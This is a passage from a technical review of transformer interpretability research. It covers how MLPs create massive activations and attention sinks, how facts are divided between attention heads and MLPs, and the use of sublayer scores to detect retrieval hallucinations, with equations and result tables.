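Direct logit attribution, which scores a component by what it adds directly to the logits, would give this MLP a low score. But when Cancedda filtered the output of one MLP at a time, the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 mattered far more than any others. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the darkest 5% of directions through.

Cancedda found good evidence that the dark directions matter mainly because they support the sink, rather than because they carry important information at every token. He swapped the filtered components between different prompts at the same position, which perturbs every token except the first, whose vector is the same in all prompts. The sharp dependence on the darkest directions disappeared, but it returned when he filtered only the first token. When he removed a quarter of all directions after layer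 12 but kept the darkest 5%, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

### How the MLP makes the vector so large

The vector at the first token contains massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls them spikes and explains how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 13B, it traces the spike to the same MLP that Cancedda found.

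The process starts with attention. The first token attends only to itself, so each early head applies a fixed linear map to it, whatever the prompt. These maps push its vector toward a particular direction $s$. An MLP then responds very strongly to this direction. For spike tokens, the activation function in the MLP's SwiGLU neurons changes its input very little, and the important neurons have two sets of input weights that point in nearly the same direction. The product of their two weighted sums is therefore close to a square, and the MLP's output in a spike coordinate $k$ is approximately

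$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot \tilde{x})^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. A token twice as aligned with $s$ gets an output four times as large. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Almost any token can produce a spike if it comes first. Sun and colleagues tried every token from the vocabularies of seven models in the first position, and 98.4% to 99.9% of them produced spikes. Periods and newlines can also spike later in a text. In early layers they attend mostly to themselves, so they pass through nearly the same linear maps as a first token.

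Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also find that spikes appear abruptly in one layer. In Qwen3-4B, that layer's MLP does most of the amplification. The normalisation before the MLP also contributes, because its learned scaling factors enlarge the first token's vector more than other tokens' vectors. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a BOS token, so a special BOS embedding can't be the cause.

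Once the spike is in the residual stream, normalisation makes the key almost the same for every spike token. For example, dividing (1000, 2, 5) and (1000, −4, 1) by their lengths gives roughly (1, 0, 0) for both, so the difference between the two tokens nearly vanishes. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 after the spike appeared. Their keys then occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. A head whose usual queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens will attend to the spike token by default.

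The spike lasts until one or a few late sublayers write nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer creates it and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels it. An MLP can therefore influence attention in almost every layer even though little of what it wrote remains at the end.

### Moving a sink in GPT-2

The strongest test of whether an MLP determines where an attention sink forms comes from GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied the smallest version, which adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the token embedding at each position $i$. The first layer's MLP transforms this vector and adds the result to it, so the position signal becomes approximately $p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$. At the first position, this signal has massive activations.

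GPT-2's heads also add a constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. This adds the term $b_Q\cdot W_K x_j$ to the score for target $j$. The term is the same for every position that attends to $j$, so if it is large, $j$ attracts attention from all of them. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first position's signal lines up with the query bias in most heads, while the signals of other positions tend to point away from it.

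The experiment used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary prose, maths problems and code. It measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text paid to the first position, across layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Swap the MLP-transformed position signal between positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% |
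| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Skip every MLP | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for three spike coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two swaps, which involve the same two positions at the same point in the model. Only swapping the signal transformed by the MLP removes the sink from the first position, so later heads attend to that position because of what the MLP wrote there. However, half of the sink remains when all the MLPs are skipped, so the MLPs strengthen it but are not its only source. Skipping every MLP is also a crude intervention, because it gives later heads inputs unlike any they received in training.

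The same mechanism can't explain attention sinks in every model. Llama models, for example, have no learned position vectors or query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same attention pattern with different circuits.

### Can spikes and sinks come apart?

Spikes and sinks usually occur at the same tokens, and Shi and colleagues treat sinks largely as a consequence of spikes. In the models they studied, sinks appear in the layer right after the spike. When they masked some of the coordinates that dominate the spike token's input to attention, the sinks weakened. Scores on five benchmarks also rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, though such small gains are weak evidence about what sinks do.

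Sun and colleagues tested the relationship by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They recorded the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), the sink ratio (roughly, the share of heads that give the first token much of their attention) and the largest activation.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
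|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Attention layers in place of all MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalisation experiments show that a model can have sinks without large spikes. An extra normalisation step limits how much any sublayer can add to the residual stream. With it, the largest activation falls by 86%, but the sink ratio hardly changes. DynamicTanh acts on each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't flatten the others. The model trained with it has even more sinks, still including the first token.

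Spikes can also exist without many sinks. When the training loss covered only positions far into a text, the largest activation grew tenfold while the sink ratio fell to 13%.

Head size matters more for sinks than the type of MLP does. With 32 heads, the sink ratio rose steadily from 4.1% to 46.0% as the head dimension grew from 8 to 128. Sun and colleagues argue that larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. Small heads also made the model worse overall, and the sink ratio tends to fall in poorly trained models, so this may explain part of the difference. But the result mostly holds when total capacity is fixed. A model with 512 heads of dimension 8 had a sink ratio of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7.

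These results contradict Shi and colleagues less than they may seem to. Weakening the spike weakens the sink in a model that has already learned to use spikes, but a model that can't form spikes during training learns another way to make a sink. An MLP's spike can therefore cause a sink in Llama 2 even though sinks in general require neither spikes nor MLPs. The model without MLPs had the highest sink ratio in the table.

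*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar separation. Adding a gate to attention halved the largest activations, while the change in attention to the first token was no larger than the variation between training runs. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left about 30% of attention on the first token.

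### Sinks as a way to do nothing

The most common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. Another, in Llama 2 7B, has varied attention patterns on code but concentrates its attention on the first token on ordinary text.

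Ran-Milo turned this pattern into a task and proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve it. Every sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token among ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS at the trigger, and zero at every other position. Under the theorem, a single softmax attention layer that solves this task with a small enough error will, with high probability, give nearly all its attention to BOS at every non-trigger position.

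The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer gives a fixed share of its attention to ordinary tokens at some non-trigger position. Its output there must be almost zero, so it must map those tokens' content to almost zero. Take two short sequences that end in the same trigger and differ in one of these tokens. The correct averages at the trigger are different, but the layer has erased the content that distinguishes the sequences, so its outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own vector they contain. That isn't enough to produce both averages, so the layer can't solve the task.

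The result depends on the attention weights summing to one. Ran-Milo also considers ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a ReLU on each score and divides by the number of positions. Its weights can all be zero at once, and he constructs a ReLU attention layer that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models formed sinks but ReLU models did not, whether they had one layer or several.

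For a model with several softmax layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. The theorems also cover only attention, without MLPs or the residual stream. In a full transformer, a later MLP could in principle subtract a head's unwanted output, so the head might not need a sink to prevent it. The proof makes it plausible that real heads need sinks, but it doesn't show that any particular sink in a language model is unavoidable.

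Sun and colleagues' experiments with gates support the idea that sinks act as an off switch for a head. When they gave each head a gate that could scale down its output depending on the current vector, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and perplexity stayed the same. A fixed gate that couldn't respond to the input only reduced the ratio to 41.3%. Other experiments found that gating barely changed attention to the first token, so the effect probably depends on the gate's design.

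Sun and colleagues add that sinks help heads focus on nearby words. A head that usually needs only the last few tokens can put its remaining attention on the first token instead of spreading it over distant text. This would explain why sinks became rare when the training loss excluded early positions.

It is less clear whether softmax is the only source of sinks. Ran-Milo notes that earlier work found none in Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of softmax attention. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Mamba that strengthens with depth. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that softmax forces sinks on a certain task. The two findings may also rest on different measurements, since Mamba has no softmax weights and researchers must first define what counts as attention.

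### Sinks as a way to broadcast

The competing explanation is that a sink sends something useful to every token that attends to it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, argue that both kinds exist and that attention patterns can't distinguish them. The vector that the head copies from the sink can. If a head gives a share $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the sink and its output has length at most $\delta$, the copied vector's length is at most

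$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest vector that the head could copy from any token. With 95% of attention on the sink, an output no longer than 0.05 and a $V_{\max}$ of 1, the limit is about 0.11. A sink used for doing nothing must therefore have a short copied vector. A broadcasting sink has one of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

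Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a vision transformer, and tested them by changing the vectors that heads copied. Setting the copied vector to zero had little effect for the do-nothing sinks but a large effect for the broadcasting ones. Replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with the corresponding vector from a different image changed the sink's effect much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. The broadcasting sinks thus sent mostly the same information for every image, so it works more like a constant added to each token than a summary of the image.

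In newly trained vision models, gating reduced the average number of do-nothing sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the average for broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Fesser and colleagues take this as a sign that changing how heads switch off can move shared computation elsewhere. If the same happens in language models, a low sink ratio after gating wouldn't show that gating had changed only how heads switch off.

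In a vision model, every image patch can attend to every other, so a sink can gather information from the whole image, but the first token in a language model can't attend to anything after it. If that token is a BOS token, its vector is the same for every prompt, so it can broadcast only a constant. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks in models that process both images and text encode global information that affects the output. Some of those sinks come from the image encoder, so they don't face the same restriction.

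A mid-text period or newline could in principle collect information about the preceding text. But if it has a spike, normalisation leaves it with nearly the same vector as every other spike token. Heads use that vector to compute both the key and what they copy, so such a sink can carry little information specific to the text. This argument doesn't apply to models that form sinks without spikes. In those models, replacing the copied vector, as in Fesser and colleagues' test, would be a direct way to check whether sinks carry such information.

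## Do attention and MLPs divide the work between context and stored knowledge?

In the strongest form of the common view, MLP weights store everything a model knows about the world, and attention heads only fetch information from the prompt. If this were true, a researcher could tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt by checking which sublayers produced it. GPT-2's greater-than circuit seems to fit this view, since heads carry the start year from the prompt and MLPs supply the knowledge of which years come later.

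### How MLPs came to look like memories

The idea that MLPs work as memories comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. Earlier networks with an explicit memory compared their input with a list of key vectors, turned the similarities into weights with a softmax, and returned a weighted sum of value vectors. An MLP does nearly the same without the softmax. Each neuron's input weights $w_i$ act as a key, its output weights $v_i$ as a value, and its activation sets how much of the value to add to the output. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that its value encodes which tokens tend to follow that pattern.

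The simplest such pattern is a single token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a linear layer, used in earlier work in place of an MLP, that stores a whole table of bigrams (which token follows which):

$$W_F = \sum_{t}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u\mid t)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(t)^\top.$$

Here $\pi(u\mid t)$ is the probability that token $u$ follows token $t$, $w_E(t)$ is the embedding of $t$, and $w_U(u)$ is the direction that raises the logit of $u$. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, multiplying $W_F$ by the embedding of "Los" leaves only the terms for "Los". These terms give each possible next token its log probability, which the softmax turns back into a probability. The formula doesn't require an MLP, because any matrix that maps embeddings to logits could hold the same table of log probabilities, including the one an attention head uses to copy.

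The evidence that MLPs store facts, and not just word statistics, came from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored one component's output to its value from the first run. The component's indirect effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer. If restoring the component raised the probability of "France" from 5% to 35%, the effect would be 0.30. The early MLPs had large effects at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues also changed individual facts by editing MLP weights, and later edited 10,000 facts this way.

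*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) cites later findings that successfully editing a fact in a given layer doesn't reliably show that the model had stored it there. The edit may add a "loud" new fact that drowns out the old one.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues proposed a three-step account of factual recall. First, MLPs at the subject add many facts about it to its vector, before the model processes the words that specify which fact is needed. Next, attention carries information about the relation ("is in the country of") to the final token. Finally, later attention heads at the final token extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

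This account differs from the strongest form of the common view. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" doesn't contain the word "Italy", yet a head writes "Italy" at the final position because an MLP added it to the vector at "Colosseum". Scoring components by what they add directly to the logits would attribute the fact to the head rather than the MLP. The MLP's step also depends on attention. An MLP at "Tower" can't recognise the Eiffel Tower unless a head has brought over "Eiffel", and the same is true of words split across two tokens.

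### Why training might put bigrams in the MLP

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied why training would divide the work between attention and MLPs. They distinguish distributional associations, which depend only on the last token, from in-context reasoning, which depends on several tokens that may be far apart. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a good guess from "to" alone, while "Mary" is a good guess only if Mary appeared earlier.

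Their synthetic task mixes the two. Each sequence has 256 characters, which mostly follow one another with the same frequencies as in a small collection of Shakespeare. One fixed character serves as a trigger. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen answer, which follows the trigger half of the time. The other half of the time, a noise token follows it, and this token is the same in every sequence. The model must predict what follows a trigger at the end of the sequence. It can find the answer only by looking back through the sequence, but it needs only the trigger to learn that the noise token is likely.

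A two-layer transformer trained on this task gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. The second layer's attention had learned to attend only to places where the trigger was followed by the answer rather than the noise token. The model learned the noise token within a few steps of training and learned to find the answer more slowly.

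To explain this order, they analysed a simpler model, with one attention layer and a linear layer in place of the MLP, after a single step of training from zero weights. They measured the margin by which each part favours the noise token over all others. Suppose the step uses $m$ sequences, the noise token has probability $\alpha$, and there are $N$ ordinary tokens and $T$ positions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the margins are

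$$\text{MLP: } \eta_f\left(\alpha \pm \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad \text{attention: } \eta_v\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{N} \pm \Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{mTN}} + \tfrac{1}{N\sqrt{m}} + \tfrac{1}{m}\Big]\right),$$

where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, the MLP's signal exceeds its error once $m$ is above about 4. Attention's signal is only about 0.008, so the $1/m$ term alone is larger until $m$ reaches about 130.

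This happens because every sequence ends with the trigger, so the linear layer receives the trigger's embedding at full strength each time. The updates from different sequences then reinforce one another. The attention layer hasn't yet learned which tokens to attend to, so it returns an average over the whole sequence. Any one character makes up only about $1/N$ of that average, and the rest varies from sequence to sequence. Attention could learn the association too, but it would need many more examples.

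Once the MLP has learned to predict the noise token, one more training step on unlimited data makes attention favor positions right after a trigger and, among these, positions with a real answer over those with the noise token. So what attention learns depends on what the MLP has already learned. Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift when they fine-tuned a model trained without the noise token. At first its second-layer attention attended to every token that followed a trigger, but after training with noise it attended only to the correct ones.

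In a model without MLPs, attention learned both parts. Its value matrix stored the noise association in its weakest direction, and with that direction removed, the model's answers were mostly correct. Attention can therefore store the bigram in this task, but when the model has an MLP, the bigram ends up there because the MLP learns it faster.

### Truncating the MLPs of trained models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same split in Pythia-1B. They used LASER, a method introduced by Sharma and colleagues that replaces a weight matrix with its closest approximation of much lower rank, which keeps only the strongest directions. Truncating MLP weights this way changed the model's predictions after "Madrid is located in" as follows.

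| Next token | Full model | Truncated MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

They found the same effect on 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". Truncation raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. Training snapshots showed the same order of learning as in the synthetic task. The model consistently predicted "the" between about 10 and 1,000 steps, and started to prefer the right name only after about 2,000 steps.

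This is good evidence that the weaker directions of some MLP matrices favour generic words. It is much weaker evidence for the common view, which holds that MLPs store facts such as "Madrid is in Spain". Chen and colleagues instead count factual recall as in-context reasoning, because it combines a subject and a relation from the prompt, and so group it with the tasks that need attention. The result also doesn't show that "Spain" came from attention, since the truncated matrices kept their strongest directions, which could have supplied it. The full model still had the fact, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain" and predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "in the country of".

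The effect on harder problems was mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, truncation raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, with the standard eight. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 percentage points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. The losses with eight examples suggest that the discarded directions do more than interfere with the models' use of context.

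### Scoring both sublayers for hallucination

The division has a practical use if it lets people detect when a model ignores the text it was given. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Models still sometimes make claims that the documents contradict or don't support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to detect these hallucinations by scoring how much attention heads use the documents and how much MLPs use stored knowledge. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a dataset of responses with hallucinations marked by people.

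The external context score belongs to one head at one generated token. It takes the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final-layer vectors into a vector $e$, and compares $e$ with the generated token's own final-layer vector $x_n$:

$$E = \frac{e\cdot x_n}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n\rVert}.$$

The parametric knowledge score belongs to one MLP. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream just before and just after the MLP, which gives two probability distributions over the next token, $p$ and $q$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

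$$P = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both scores are then averaged over the tokens of a response.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. MLPs in later layers had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated responses. The heads whose context scores tracked the hallucination labels most closely also tended to be copying heads, though the correlation with a measure of copying was moderate (0.46). The same measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the difference in a head's context score between truthful and hallucinated responses.

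To detect hallucinations, they add up the knowledge scores of selected MLPs and subtract the context scores of selected copying heads, with fitted weights. On RAGTruth, this combined score's correlation with the labels was 0.40 for Llama-2-7B, 0.55 for the 13B version and 0.45 for Llama-3-8B. Detectors are commonly graded by the chance that they rank a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The better of their two versions reached 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 on the three models, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method.

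The detector works somewhat better than its rivals, but that doesn't show that its scores measure what their names suggest. The knowledge score measures how much an MLP changes the prediction, regardless of direction. Suppose the document's answer and a wrong answer each have a probability of 50% before the MLP. The score is about 0.10 whether the MLP raises the document's answer to 90% or lowers it to 10%. An MLP that helps to complete a name copied from the document would therefore count as relying on memory.

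The context score has a similar problem because it compares final-layer vectors, which every MLP in the model affects. The same difference appears in 98% of heads, which suggests that the score mostly reflects how closely the whole response resembles the document. In the version that usually performed best, a separate embedding model compares passages of the response with the passages that the heads attended to, so the comparison doesn't use the model's own vectors.

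Sun, Zang and colleagues also compared hallucinations with truthful responses to questions that the model could answer without the document. Knowledge scores were lower for the questions it could answer, though one might expect the opposite if the score measured the use of stored knowledge. The score may instead measure how unsettled the prediction is when it reaches the late MLPs.

To test causation on truthful responses, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of the five MLPs most related to hallucination by ten. Each change raised the model's loss on the truthful text more than the same change to nearby heads or MLPs did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes both mechanisms as causally validated, which seems too strong. The controls show that these components matter more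 than their neighbours for producing truthful text. But multiplying an MLP's output by ten creates a condition that does not occur in normal use, and a higher loss on a truthful response is not the same as a hallucination.

In a milder intervention, Sun, Zang and colleagues scaled up the copying heads and scaled down the selected MLPs when the detector flagged a token. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful, but it is less clear why this helps. In a check on hallucinated responses, the heads had attended to the right part of the document 77.5% of the time, so most failures happened after the heads had found the information. The researchers suspect that other heads, known as copy-suppression heads, cancel what the copying heads write. If they are right, whether the model follows the document or its stored knowledge depends partly on interactions between attention heads.

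### Heads that contribute facts

Chughtai and colleagues found a more direct problem for the common view when they examined which components raise the right answer's logit at the end of a factual prompt. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, on a small handwritten set of facts about subjects such as sports, countries and capital cities. They split each head's direct effect on the logits by the tokens it copied from.

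Some heads, called subject heads, copy mostly from the subject and raise the scores of facts about it regardless of the question. One raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about his country. Relation heads copy mostly from the words for the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as many different countries, with little regard for the subject. Replacing the output of the strongest relation heads with their output on other prompts didn't reduce performance on average, so they don't seem to depend on the subject even indirectly. Mixed heads combine the behavior of subject and relation heads. A head counts as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its effect on the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true.

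The correct answer gets the highest logit because both subject heads and relation heads raise it. Suppose subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the others have 2, which gives "Italy" about 79% of the probability among the three. With only one group of heads, "Italy" would tie with "Rome" or "Spain".

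The MLPs at the final token behaved like relation heads. They raised the scores of many sports or countries without favouring the right one, and the subject had little effect. So at the position where the model produces its answer, attention heads supply the fact about the subject, while MLPs supply the general category.

Subject heads still read from a vector that earlier MLPs have enriched, so this doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts. But a head that turns the vector for a basketball player into the word "basketball" needs an OV matrix that links the two, and the model learns that matrix in training. The fact is spread across the MLP that wrote something about the player and the head that converts it into a word, so there may be no single answer to which of them stores it.

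*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also suggests that attention and MLPs work together to memorise information. It compares standard transformers with several altered versions, including one whose attention weights are random and don't depend on the input. The standard models memorised more than any of the altered ones.

### Building an MLP out of attention heads

The mathematical boundary between the two sublayers is also less sharp than their usual descriptions imply. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one attention head can implement one MLP neuron.

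The construction adds a bias token, whose only content is a 1 in an extra dimension, and restricts the head so that each token can attend only to itself and to the bias token. Let $z = w\cdot x$ be the neuron's pre-activation, with any bias folded into the weights. The head gives its own token a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-z$. It copies $z$ from its own token and 0 from the bias token. After the softmax, its output is

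$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\cdot z \;+\; \frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}\cdot 0 \;=\; \mathrm{SiLU}(z),$$

multiplied by the output weights $v$. SiLU is a smooth activation function close to ReLU. For $z = 2$, the head gives itself 88% of its attention and writes $1.76\,v$. For $z=-2$, it gives itself 12% and writes $-0.24\,v$. When $z$ is very negative, nearly all the attention goes to the bias token and the head writes almost nothing, much as heads in language models use an attention sink to do nothing.

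Rescaled versions of SiLU approximate other activation functions, with a maximum error of about 0.02 for GeLU and an arbitrarily small error for ReLU. Repeating the construction for every neuron converts a transformer of this type into one with attention alone. This is impractical, since GPT-2 Small would need 3,072 more heads in each layer on top of its existing 12. The theorem also covers only ordinary neurons, not the gated ones in models such as Llama 3.

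This rules out one argument for the common view, namely that attention by its nature can't store what an MLP stores. It gives very little evidence about what trained heads do, because the constructed heads are MLP neurons rewritten as attention and move nothing between tokens except a constant.

### Tests in newer models

Some recent work supports the division. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested vision-language models on pictures that conflicted with common knowledge. A small set of heads in the upper layers largely determined whether the output followed the picture or the model's stored knowledge. Attention tended to favour the picture, while MLPs reinforced the stored knowledge.

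*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, to fine-tune models to use mathematical theorems. Training only the MLPs worked about as well as training every layer on most benchmarks, and slightly better on geometry problems with diagrams. The paper infers that MLPs play a larger part in storing theorems. This inference has the same weakness as the earlier editing experiments, because a new fact can be added in a place where the model may not otherwise keep it.

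The broadest test, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model got right. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token recovered the answer, as in the original work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention recovered much of it too.

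They then ran the test in reverse. They started from a run in which the answer had recovered and put back the corrupted output of one sublayer, using the layers where the effects had been most concentrated in each model. The table shows the share of the recovery that disappeared.

| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
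| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test the MLPs matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where it had looked important. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a corrupted attention layer. They therefore tried a third test, from Geva's 2023 work, which sets a sublayer's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens at that position resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention in the Qwen models greatly reduced this count, and they concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

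A simpler explanation is that the early heads at the last subject token also bring in the rest of the subject's name. Restoring them after noise has scrambled the name would give the MLPs the right name to look up, and blocking them would leave the MLPs with a fragment. Both results would follow even if the attention weights stored no facts. Choe and colleagues suggest differences in how models split subjects into tokens as a possible cause. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly. GPT-2 Large showed a strong contribution from early attention, and blocking early attention hurt Llama 3.2 3B more than blocking early MLPs did, while the reverse was true for Llama 3.1 8B.

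Attention heads don't keep fixed roles. Earlier work had labelled some of them "context heads" and others "memory heads", according to whether they promote information from the prompt or stored knowledge. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the four strongest context heads on prompts where a wrong answer had been substituted into the text. When the text instead argued coherently for the wrong answer, two of the four acted as memory heads. The paper concludes that a component's role depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that intervening on a single head may therefore not reliably steer a model toward either source.

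Context can also change whether a model retrieves a stored fact. *Three Regimes* cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six language models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases when a passage was added to the question, even if the passage was irrelevant. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on models that handle both images and text. When a prompt names an entity, MLPs at the entity's tokens promote stored facts about it. If the prompt also contains relevant text, early attention heads at those tokens attend to it, and this suppresses the later MLPs.

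To separate the two sublayers' effects, the researchers blocked attention from the entity to the supplied text, either letting the change affect downstream MLPs or preventing it from doing so. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that passes through the MLPs. For entities named in text, early suppression of stored facts explains why the model favors the supplied information. For entities shown in images, MLPs promoted stored facts with about the same strength, but without the same early suppression.

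If something similar happens in Llama 2, the two ReDeEP scores aren't independent. When heads make little use of the document, they would also suppress the MLPs less, so the MLPs would promote more stored knowledge. The fitted weights on the two scores would then not show how much each sublayer contributed to the hallucination.

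## Which statistics measure joint activity, and when do they mislead?

To test whether two quantities, such as the ReDeEP scores, rise and fall together, researchers run a model on many tokens, record a measurement from each sublayer at every token, and compute a statistic. Two reasonable statistics can give opposite answers about the same data. No statistic of this kind can show that one sublayer acts on the other, because that requires an intervention.

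### What to record

The simplest record is one number per token, such as a neuron's activation, the norm (length) of a sublayer's output, or the amount that output adds to a particular token's logit. One number is easy to compare but discards much of the information. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the norm of each attention head's output while models generated 100-token responses. A head that writes (3, 4) at one token and (−3, −4) at the next has a norm of 5 both times, so this record shows no change although the output has reversed. They list the use of norms among their study's limitations.

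We can instead keep each sublayer's whole output vector. For $n$ tokens and a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, one layer's attention outputs form an $n \times d$ matrix $A$, and its MLP outputs form a matrix $M$ of the same shape. Their rows for token $t$ are $a_t$ and $m_t$.

It's better to record what each sublayer adds than the running total in the residual stream. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, found that the streams at consecutive layers of OPT-175B had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and explained this by the residual connections. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new streams is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995, whatever the layer has computed. Liu and colleagues made sensible use of this similarity, to predict early which components the next layer would need. But *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning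 via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95%. That inference is risky, because in the example above, the input to a later neuron that reads only along the new vector would go from 0 to 1.

### Measures for single numbers

Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers after subtracting their means:

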